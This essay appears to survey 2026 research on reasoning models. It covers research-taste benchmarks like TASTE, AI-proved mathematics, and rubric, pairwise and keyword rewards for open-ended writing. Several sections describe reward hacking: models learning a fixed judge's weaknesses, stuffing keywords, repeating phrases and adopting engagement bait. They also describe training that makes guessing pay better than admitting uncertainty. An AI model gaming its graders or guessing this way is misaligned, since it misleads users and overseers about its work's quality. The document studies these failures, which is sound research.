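GDPval's tasks give the model the full context in a single request, whereas real clients often leave facts out. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5, a strong reasoning model, did worse on the shortened requests and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experiment included no non-reasoning model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether reasoning makes this weakness better or worse.

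*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that models were also unreliable at asking for context in the original HealthBench tests, even as average scores doubled in a year. Models had improved by June 2026. Physicians who reviewed 3,500 answers for OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek necessary context less often than older models or physicians writing their own replies. OpenAI ran the comparison on its own product, and its account does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of the physicians' feedback.

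The case for expecting harm from RLVR is clearest when a model should abstain. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem it can barely solve, declining seven times and guessing correctly once. GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal −0.38, so training makes guessing more likely. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, guessing would raise the expected reward only when the model was more likely than not to be right.

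This may partly explain why o1-preview so often wrote full plans for planning problems with impossible goals. An adviser with that habit would produce a detailed strategy for a client whose aims cannot be achieved.

Later reasoning models are not necessarily worse in practice, because developers also train them to avoid false claims. OpenAI reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, with a language model checking the claims against the web. GPT-5.6 Sol could have made fewer errors because it knew more, thought for longer or declined to answer more often, and a client would want to know which. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* therefore usefully scores accuracy and hallucination separately on its test of factual knowledge, although accuracy counts for twice as much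 in its overall index.

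## Judging which research is worth doing

By December 2026 AI had proved major conjectures in mathematics. But in TASTE, a test published that August, even the best model was at most slightly better than chance at predicting which of two research proposals an expert would prefer. TASTE is small, and its labels are ten researchers' opinions of the proposals, not measures of how the research turned out. It still suggests that models can become extraordinary at research whose results can be checked without becoming good at deciding what to research. In the field that TASTE covers, AI agents have already outperformed experienced researchers on problems where the agents had a score to improve.

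### Hundreds of proofs on problems that people chose

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and settled special cases of another 27%. For 42%, the model also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published a Lean version of that proof too.

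Lean checks formal proofs automatically, so developers can reward a correct proof much as they reward a correct numerical answer. This removes much of the difficulty that led DeepSeek to leave proofs out of R1's training.

The model made progress on 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, but it did not have to find those problems itself. Mathematicians have spent years deciding that a famous open problem matters. Most researchers have to choose among questions that nobody has ranked for them, and a proof checker can't help them choose.

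### How TASTE records expert preferences

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on proposals for AI safety research. They started with 93 proposals that people had presented in Anthropic's fellowship programme. From these, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated them. One question came from an imaginary team whose defences against malicious instructions did well in tests but failed against new attacks in real use. Claude then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions.

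Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the new proposals. For each question, four of them read the three proposals, scored each from 1 to 5, and recorded how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion.

The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Chance would give 50%.

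| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase agreement overall. Researchers agreed clearly more often than chance only when they felt strongly after discussing a proposal, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher felt strongly about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

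To estimate how well an expert would do on these pairs, they compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The labels and scores agreed on 77% of the 85 pairs that could be checked, and on 83% of the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals. These pairs were the clearest cases. On a random pair of proposals, one expert would have predicted another's choice little better than chance.

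### Which differences the 92 pairs can support

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models at their highest reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' labels most often, at 60% of the time, and the weakest model matched them 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The standard error of a score *p* on *n* pairs is:

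√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that guesses on 92 pairs, the standard error is √(0.25 / 92), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% margin is about twice that, so any score between 40% and 60% is compatible with guessing. Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, is at the edge of this range. If all 19 had been guessing, the chance that at least one would reach 60% could have been as high as one in two.

Fable 5's score rose with effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. The increase was similar, from 46% to 58%, when it rated one proposal at a time instead of comparing two. But the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 7 points. Both formats also used the same pairs, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. No other model improved with effort in both formats.

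The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the experts is more reliable. It is about two and a half times its standard error, so the experts very probably did better on these pairs, though the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the same proposals recur across pairs. Most differences between models are too small to distinguish from chance, so they aren't evidence that newer models are getting worse.

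Only a score of about 40% or lower would be good evidence that a model does worse than guessing, so even the weakest model's 41% is not quite low enough. If a model reliably did worse than guessing, reversing all its choices would beat chance, so its choices must depend on something relevant about the proposals but use it in the wrong direction.

Some of Fable 5's choices show signs of this. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it chose correctly in only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on this. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17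 points. Some of the failure may therefore come from a habit of sticking to the request, which is useful in most of a chatbot's work.

The models' stated probabilities also shifted by up to 25 points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, so the order did not directly favour either proposal, but the models whose probabilities shifted most also tended to score worst.

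TASTE provides little evidence about whether mathematical training helped or harmed this kind of judgment, because it covers only reasoning models and includes no matched versions without that training. The low scores rule out a large benefit on these pairs, but a ten-point margin could easily include a small one.

### Whether the labels measure quality

A TASTE label records which proposal one researcher preferred. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced more useful results, so a model with better foresight than the researchers would be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with them. The ten researchers also came from one fellowship and one research centre, and may have picked up the same views there.

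The recorded discussions give some idea of what the labels reflect. Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts that experiments could settle, such as how widely a technique would work. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which experiments might not settle. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal.

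Researchers outside the discussion usually agreed with the labels, so the labels reflect more than one person's preferences. But shared opinions could explain that agreement as well as the quality of the proposals could. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' preferences, some models did better, but their explanations often relied on shortcuts such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A higher score on TASTE could therefore reflect better knowledge of the judges. A stronger test would be to fund both proposals in a few dozen pairs and have other experts judge the results without knowing which proposal the researchers had preferred.

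Other studies use citations as a substitute for quality. *TastyBench*, an early project from 2025, asked models to predict how fast papers would gain citations. It found that they did this poorly, but it also raised doubts about citations as a measure of good taste. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on 700,000 matched pairs of papers, treating the more cited paper in each pair as the better one. The trained model beat GPT-5.2 at this kind of judgment. This is evidence that models can learn to predict what a scientific community will cite, which may depend on fashion as well as merit.

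In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed the narrower question of whether a proposed method is sound. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and used the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. Reviewers can agree more easily that a method is flawed than on whether a project matters, but a project with a sound method can still be pointless.

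Two tests from November 2026 seem to conflict on where models fall short. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research plans in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that research but did far worse on concrete approaches.

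The choice of measure could explain much of this difference. A broad direction is easy to match because much of a field works on the same few subjects, but a good method can differ from the one researchers happened to use. *IdeaTaste* would also give a low score to an excellent idea that nobody pursued. Hall and Myers' result is closer to the choice that TASTE is meant to measure, and it suggests the same weakness in a different field.

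### What a measurable target changes

Anthropic reported a very different result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), published the same month as Baig and colleagues' TASTE. Claude agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception, in small models. They proposed training methods, tested them against benchmarks and used the results to decide what to try next. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

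The agents' best methods beat the researchers'. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark they had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so they were probably not just tricks for raising the score on one benchmark. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier found, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents outperformed human researchers on another well-defined safety problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

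With a measurable target, a researcher can make up for poor judgment with more attempts. Suppose a person's ideas each have a 20% chance of working and an agent's ideas only 5%. If the person has time to test three ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the agent tests 50, its chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The score then identifies the idea that worked. Without a score, each has to pick one idea before seeing any results, and the person is four times as likely to pick one that works. TASTE measures this kind of choice.

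These numbers are invented, but they fit Anthropic's finding that giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve their results. We would expect this if testing mattered more than the quality of the first guess. The comparison with people was also uneven, because a person can run only a limited number of experiments in eight hours.

More attempts may not be the whole explanation, however. Hall and Myers cite broader analyses of AI's "experimental research taste", according to which its ability to direct its own research now exceeds a human expert baseline. If so, models may be getting good at judging what to try next on a given problem while remaining poor at choosing which problem to work on.

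In Anthropic's study, people had decided that deception was worth reducing, built a benchmark for it, and judged that a higher score would mean a safer model. These steps are part of research, and they account for much of the difficulty in safety research because some of the faults that worry researchers have not yet appeared in any model.

The same limit applies to evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The independent evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

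The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it's unclear how far the result applies to messier work.

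If METR is right, AI can greatly accelerate research without having good judgment about which projects to pursue, as long as people still choose the projects or benchmarks are a good enough guide. The estimate doesn't show which of these is happening at Anthropic. It also measures progress only on well-specified tasks, so it wouldn't reveal whether a company was improving its benchmark scores quickly while neglecting more important questions.

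### Whether a solved problem brings understanding

Mathematicians have a similar worry about their own field. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that a solution matters mainly as a proxy for insight into the ideas involved. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage that process. Mathematicians also choose problems for students partly to develop the students' skills, and that benefit is lost when AI solves the problem.

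Not everyone accepts this account of understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments spread over thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 results could do new things with them, some of practical value. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave that to AI as well.

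Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release (21%). A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by searching, without a theory that explains why the claim fails. If most AI results were counterexamples, there would be reason to doubt that they bring much insight.

AI is therefore proving general statements as well as finding exceptions to them. But a general proof can be correct and still teach mathematicians little, so the count does not address the medallists' main concern. A better test would be whether mathematicians reuse the new ideas in later work, but it is too early to tell. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

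## Training directly on open-ended work with rubrics and model judges

Developers who want a model to produce better essays or advice can train it on those tasks directly, rather than rely on gains from mathematics to transfer, as long as they can score a very large number of attempts. Since 2025, researchers have scored attempts with reward models, rubrics, comparisons between texts, and keywords taken from good answers. All of these methods raise scores on open-ended tests, and in several studies people also preferred the results. But a model trained for long against a fixed judge learns to produce whatever that judge scores highly, and its work can stop improving or get worse. There is little evidence that training on math first makes this direct training cheaper.

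### Rewarding the answer and leaving the thinking free

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, combined the long chain of thought used in RLVR with the reward model used in preference training. During training, the language model receives an ordinary chatbot request and thinks at length before answering. The reward model scores only the answer, so the language model can learn any way of thinking that produces better-scoring answers.

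They used about 7,500 real user requests. For each model trained this way, they also trained a second version to answer without thinking, using the same requests and reward model. The table shows the results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both versions began by imitating answers from a Google model. Scores on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, range from −100 to 100, and the other scores range from 0 to 100.

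| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard v2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no thinking | 12.1 | 33.5 | 9.9 | 78.5 |
| Imitation, with thinking | 14.3 | 34.5 | 9.5 | 78.7 |
| Imitation and reward model, no thinking | 42.0 | 45.6 | 19.9 | 83.6 |
| Imitation and reward model, with thinking | 50.4 | 58.7 | 22.9 | 84.3 |

Thinking made little difference before reinforcement learning but added 13 points on AlpacaEval afterwards. A Qwen chat model showed a similar pattern. But in two models that started from pretraining, thinking helped less after reinforcement learning than before it. Thinking also did little for creative writing here, and it lowered one pretrained model's score from 84.2 to 80.9.

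The choice of reward model mattered more than thinking did. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a Llama model that averaged 14.8 on the three chat tests with a weak reward model and 39.0 with a strong one. Thinking added about 6 points in both cases. But with the strong reward model, the score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 61.1 before reinforcement learning to 47.7 after it.

### A rubric for a café owner

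A reward model gives a score without explaining it, whereas a rubric divides the judgment into smaller questions that a language model can answer more reliably. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, guided by a reference answer. In one version of their method, a model judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria as a share of the total weight, much like a HealthBench score.

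They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding a particular mistake, had a weight of 0.9.

Suppose a café owner asks whether to open a second branch, and mentions in passing that her only experienced manager is leaving next month. Two answers might score as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Enthusiastic answer |
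|---|---|---|---|
| Says the first café's profits must cover the second's early losses | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Compares the rent with likely sales | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Suggests a cheap trial, such as a market stall | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Avoids promising that the branch will succeed | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Reward | | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 | 1.0 / 2.9 = 0.34 |

The rubric correctly prefers the cautious answer. But even a blank reply would earn 0.31, because it promises nothing.

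Now suppose another answer has four sentences, advising the owner to check that her profits could cover early losses, compare the rent with likely sales, consider a market stall, and remember that success is not guaranteed. This answer meets every criterion and scores 1.00, but it doesn't help the owner decide. Suppose also that the cautious answer advised her to replace her manager before signing a lease. That may be the most useful advice she could get, but it adds nothing to the answer's score because the rubric's author didn't think of it. If GRPO compared the three answers, the bland answer would get an advantage of +0.88 and the cautious answer +0.52. Training would reinforce the worse advice about 1.7 times as strongly.

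Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10. A judge that gives an overall mark can penalise an empty answer that ticks every box, although it may still overlook the manager. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

| Source of the judge's mark | HealthBench score |
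|---|---|
| The judge's own opinion | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with either a reference answer or a rubric alone raised the HealthBench score by about 8 points, and using a reference answer to write the rubric added about 4 more. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it favours models that have learned to satisfy them. In a separate experiment on science questions, the rubric-trained model also did better on GPQA Diamond, but that test is multiple-choice, so the result is evidence about questions with definite answers rather than advice.

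Rubrics based on reference answers can also contain the references' mistakes. In one published example, an essential criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 units of a drug, the dose in the reference. If that dose were wrong, training would teach the model to recommend it.

### Comparing one text with another

Judging which of two stories is better may be easier than deciding whether one deserves a 7 or an 8. Liu and colleagues therefore had a model judge compare each attempt with a strong reference text, and rewarded the attempt with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Qwen3-8B scored 71.84 on WritingBench before training. Reinforcement learning with PPO raised this to 73.42 when the judge scored each attempt on its own, and to 78.42 when it compared the attempt with the reference. The advantage of comparison was smaller with GRPO, a newer algorithm (77.87 against 75.20).

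Liu and colleagues then tried to teach the model to revise. One language model wrote a draft, and a judge scored it against a rubric and listed its faults. The first model restated these criticisms as its own thoughts, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that", and revised the draft. The researchers kept only revisions that raised the score. They used about 3,000 of the resulting examples for supervised fine-tuning, then applied reinforcement learning on 5,000 requests.

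| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None of these | 71.84 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 78.42 |
| Imitating a larger reasoning model | 78.82 |
| Imitating only the final texts from the revision data | 76.70 |
| Imitating the revision data in full | 80.71 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 82.22 |
| The same, plus a process reward | 83.80 |

The process reward scores how the model revises as well as its final text. A model judge finds each passage in the chain of thought where the model identifies a problem and proposes a solution. The passage earns +1 if the problem is real, the solution fits the rubric, and the final text carries it out. Otherwise it earns −1. The process reward is the average of these scores, so if three of four passages pass, it is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5.

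Training combines this number with the reward for the final text, but only if the text at least ties with the reference. A model therefore cannot earn credit for impressive self-criticism if its essay is bad. However, an odd side effect is that a text that loses can score higher than one that ties. If the two parts count equally, a text that ties but whose revisions all fail earns (0.5 − 1) / 2 = −0.25, while a text that loses earns 0.

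The process reward added 1.6 points and shortened the chains of thought by about 20%. But training the model to imitate a larger reasoning model had already added 7 points without special revision data, so teaching revision accounts for only part of the 12-point gain. Liu and colleagues also tested a model from a 2025 project on "reverse-engineered reasoning", which starts with a finished text and reconstructs thoughts that could have led to it. That model scored 73.10, barely above the original Qwen3-8B.

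A pairwise judge doesn't have to be stronger than the writer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of the model to compare its attempts. Each attempt's reward was the share of the others it beat. This works only if the model can judge attempts better than it can write them (a generation-verification gap), so they first checked that Qwen models could pick out their own better stories. GPT-5.2 preferred the stories the models picked to ones chosen at random, and the advantage was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one.

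### Keywords in the right order

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use no judge during training. Beforehand, a language model lists the main points of a good reference answer and picks out keywords for each. It also writes small programs that check for measurable features of the reference's style, such as length and formatting. During training, ordinary software scores each attempt's content against the keywords and its style with the programs. The reward is the average of the two scores.

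To compute the content score for each point, the software finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the reference and the model's answer, then divides its length by the number of keywords in whichever text has more. If the reference has "rent, sales, profit, trial" and the model writes "rent, profit, trial", the shared sequence has three keywords, so the score is 3/4. If the model instead repeats the keywords until its answer contains 12, the score is at most 4/12.

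The method failed without this rule. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the model just for including more keywords, it wrote long answers stuffed with them and averaged 17.8 on five open-ended tests, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content reward. It averaged 31.1 with the ordered version.

That was higher than the same Qwen model's scores with a reward model (28.8) or a rubric judge (28.3), and slightly higher than the score from SFT on ten times as many examples (30.5). Computing the reward added less than 1% to the running time. But a sound argument scores badly if it uses different concepts from the reference answers, which is a bigger problem for strategy or fiction than for routine requests.

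### Training the judge on expert preferences

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for stories. It reads two continuations of a story, analyses qualities such as coherence and originality, and chooses one. It agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.1% for an ordinary reward model. Chance would be 50%.

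When the researchers trained the same story model with each kind of reward and changed nothing else, human evaluators preferred the version trained with the new judge in 62.7% of comparisons. It is less clear how much the judge's training relied on experts, because the main text describes more than 4,000 training pairs labelled by screenwriters, while an appendix attributes the preference data to language models.

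Meta researchers found a more basic problem with standard judges, which usually preferred a model's writing to a well-written original. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from each of a set of well-written research papers and had language models write replacements of similar length. Judges that compared the two versions preferred the model's in 63.5–84.6% of cases. They always preferred the model's version when they used rubrics written by a language model.

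Those rubrics rewarded coverage, much like the rubric in the café example. They listed claims, methods and results that a good section should mention, so a model could score well by squeezing a summary of the whole paper into it. Human authors lost marks for details they had left out on purpose.

Li, Jin and colleagues then used the human sections to improve the rubrics. One model wrote rubrics, and a second repeatedly revised the first model's instructions so that the expert's text would score further above the model-written text. On papers not used in this process, the average human score rose from 4.2 points below the model average to 2.8 points above it. The improved rubrics rewarded careful selection and economy more than coverage. The researchers used them to train Qwen3.5-27B, and repeated the method with stories and Wikipedia articles.

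The method assumes that the human text is better. This is reasonable for prize-winning novelists, but a judge trained this way could also learn to reward any feature that distinguishes human prose from a model's. As a check, the researchers scored human papers of different quality. The best papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points and the weakest by 0.37, so the rubrics seem to respond to quality as well as human authorship.

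### Which gains human readers confirmed

Gunjal, Liu, Jiang and their colleagues rely mainly on model judges and automatic tests. The other studies also asked people:

| Study | Who judged | Trained model's opponent | Result for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues, stories | Three professional annotators, 500 comparisons each | The same model before training | Preferred 70.5% of the time |
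| Li, Lei and colleagues, stories | Human evaluators, 300 prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Won 59.1%, lost 25.4%, tied the rest |
| Li, Jin and colleagues, paper sections | The researchers, blind | The same model before training | Won 16, lost 2 |
| Li, Jin and colleagues, stories | The researchers, blind | The same model before training | Won 19, lost 1 |

Bhaskar and colleagues also report that people preferred a thinking Llama model to the non-thinking version. Together, the four studies are good evidence that direct training can improve prose for human readers, not only for model judges.

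The smallest tests need the most caution. Results of 16–2 and 19–1 are very unlikely to be luck, but the judges had developed the method, knew which faults it was meant to remove, and could probably guess which model had written some of the texts. Motwani and colleagues' larger test compares the trained model with the original, not with one trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that their method beats ordinary rubric training comes from model judges. None of these human tests covers business strategy, or advice that someone then followed.

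### Whether math makes direct training cheaper

Toner guessed that models with strong reasoning would need only modest sets of hand-made examples to become good at many other tasks. The datasets in these studies are modest. Bhaskar and colleagues needed about 7,500 requests for reinforcement learning, and Jiang and colleagues spent $21.36 on a commercial language model to prepare their data. But stronger models supplied many of the examples, references and rubrics, so the small datasets and low cost may owe more to those models than to the reasoning ability of the model being trained.

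Jiang and colleagues come closest to varying the amount of math. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on 10,000 problems or requests in different proportions:

| Training data | Average on math tests | Average on open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Math only | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Open-ended requests only | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |

Training on math alone produced 60% of the open-ended gain from direct training, and training on open-ended requests alone produced 64% of the math gain from direct training. Since transfer was about equally strong in both directions, much of it may come from something both kinds of training teach, such as how to give a complete answer. The model had only been pretrained, so it had a lot to learn about giving complete answers.

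In the mixed run, replacing half the open-ended requests with math lowered the score by only 0.4 points. This seems to support Toner, but Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on 5,000 open-ended requests alone. If that model also scored about 30, the math would have contributed almost nothing to the open-ended result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes another experiment in which training on a mixture of checkable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than training on either kind alone. That result supports combining them, but it doesn't show that earlier math training reduces the number of open-ended examples a model needs.

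Bhaskar and colleagues tested the order Toner had in mind, with reasoning training before open-ended training. They applied their own open-ended training to OpenThinker2-7B, a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason about math. The table compares the resulting model with two other Qwen models of the same size, using the average of the four tests in the Llama table above.

| Starting point | Before open-ended reinforcement learning | After |
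|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2 | 37.4 | 40.5 |
| Pretrained Qwen, after imitating chat answers | 31.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen chat model, after imitating chat answers | 33.6 | 48.3 |

The math-trained model started ahead and finished last, which is some evidence against Toner's guess, though not strong. OpenThinker2 learned by imitating another model's long solutions rather than through RLVR, and that kind of SFT can disturb a model more than RLVR does. The comparison also includes only one math-trained model and one amount of open-ended training.

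A better experiment would take two identical models, train one with RLVR on math and code, then train both on increasing amounts of open-ended work. If Toner is right, the math-trained model should need fewer open-ended examples for human readers to rate its work as highly as the other model's.

### Learning the judge's weaknesses

Training with rubrics or comparisons can still lead to reward hacking, the risk that made DeepSeek limit R1's preference training to 400 steps. When Motwani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on stories with a fixed rubric, its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. Its stories also began to repeat phrases and sometimes included stray words in other languages.

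They also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. This is more direct evidence than DeepSeek's falling programming score, because the decline was in the same kind of work the reward was supposed to improve. But model judges scored the stories, so we don't know how large the decline would seem to human readers.

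The Meta experiment shows the same problem with a carefully designed rubric. After one round of training on paper sections, the model scored 11.0 on the rubric used in training, compared with 10 for the human original. On a second rubric not used in training, its score fell from 10.4 to 7.0. In the story experiment, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human texts, but the rubric score did not reflect this change.

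Thinking changes how a model exploits the reward signal. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models without a chain of thought tended to overuse obvious features such as bullet lists, while thinking models adopted subtler habits such as engagement bait. A developer could easily count and penalise bullet points, but manipulative phrasing is harder to detect.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

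- **Changing the criteria during training.** Motwani and colleagues added a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest received half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest. Their story model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps and finished with a 73.9% win rate against the original, compared with 57.5% for the fixed rubric. Pairwise comparison without the changing criteria reached 69.6%, so most of the gain on stories came from comparing attempts. On HealthBench, where criteria are easier to check, changing them accounted for most of the gain.
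- **Writing new rubrics for the trained model.** Li, Jin and colleagues looked for faults that remained after the first round, wrote a second rubric, and trained on both. The score on the second rubric recovered from 7.0 to 10.4. On a third rubric, used only for testing, the model scored 9.6, up from 8.4 before any of this training.
- **Measuring style with software.** They also rewarded the story model for matching human texts on features such as sentence length and punctuation. The average sentence fell from 27 words to 20, and the rubric score stayed the same.

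These remedies work only on faults that a person or another model can detect. The Meta researchers' method raised the score on Wikipedia articles only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where the human text scores 10. The researchers think the judge used in training was too weak to recognise what made the human articles better.

### What AI companies have disclosed

DeepSeek has said that V4 uses a model that grades answers against rubrics, and OpenAI has described using physicians' feedback to improve ChatGPT's health advice. These disclosures show that developers train current models directly on open-ended work, but not how much of the improvement comes from that training and how much from training on mathematics and code.

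Several of the more detailed accounts come from company researchers working on smaller models. Alibaba employees developed the revision and storytelling methods, Huawei employees the keyword method, and Microsoft researchers helped develop the changing rubric. Their papers do not establish whether the companies' commercial models use these methods.

Meta's researchers used their learned rubrics to train a Qwen model instead of Meta's Muse Spark. On paper sections, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 7.5, below the untrained Qwen model's 8.1 and the trained one's 9.6. The researchers acknowledge that the rubrics may favour the model trained on them, but that cannot explain why Muse Spark also scored below the untrained model. They suggest that the industry's focus on checkable rewards may be making models worse at communicating with people, though their experiments do not test this.

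## The uneven ability profile and its possible causes

Language models are much better at some kinds of work than at others, and the lack of automatic checkers explains only part of this. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on a set of small computer games, even though people could beat every game and software could score the results. By November one model scored 100%. Weak writing and advice may also have other causes, including developers' priorities, missing information and the difficulty of measuring quality, though none of these explains every case.

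### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, traces it to a 2023 paper by Ethan Mollick and colleagues, which described a "jagged technological frontier" where AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem no harder. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model jagged if it performs like an expert on many difficult tasks but fails others that most people find simple. By that definition, a weak model that got steadily worse as tasks got harder for people would not be jagged.

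The gaps in AI ability have changed since 2023. In an earlier essay, *The Shape of AI*, Mollick gave simple visual puzzles and running a vending machine as examples of things AI did badly. In November 2026 he wrote that jaggedness was no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which made it harder to describe. He considered Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. The gaps he still found were in taste and judgment. For example, its first version of the Auden course was joyless. He also stopped Fable from launching the business it had devised because he worried that it would charge customers for something poor.

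### A small model that fails the easiest puzzles

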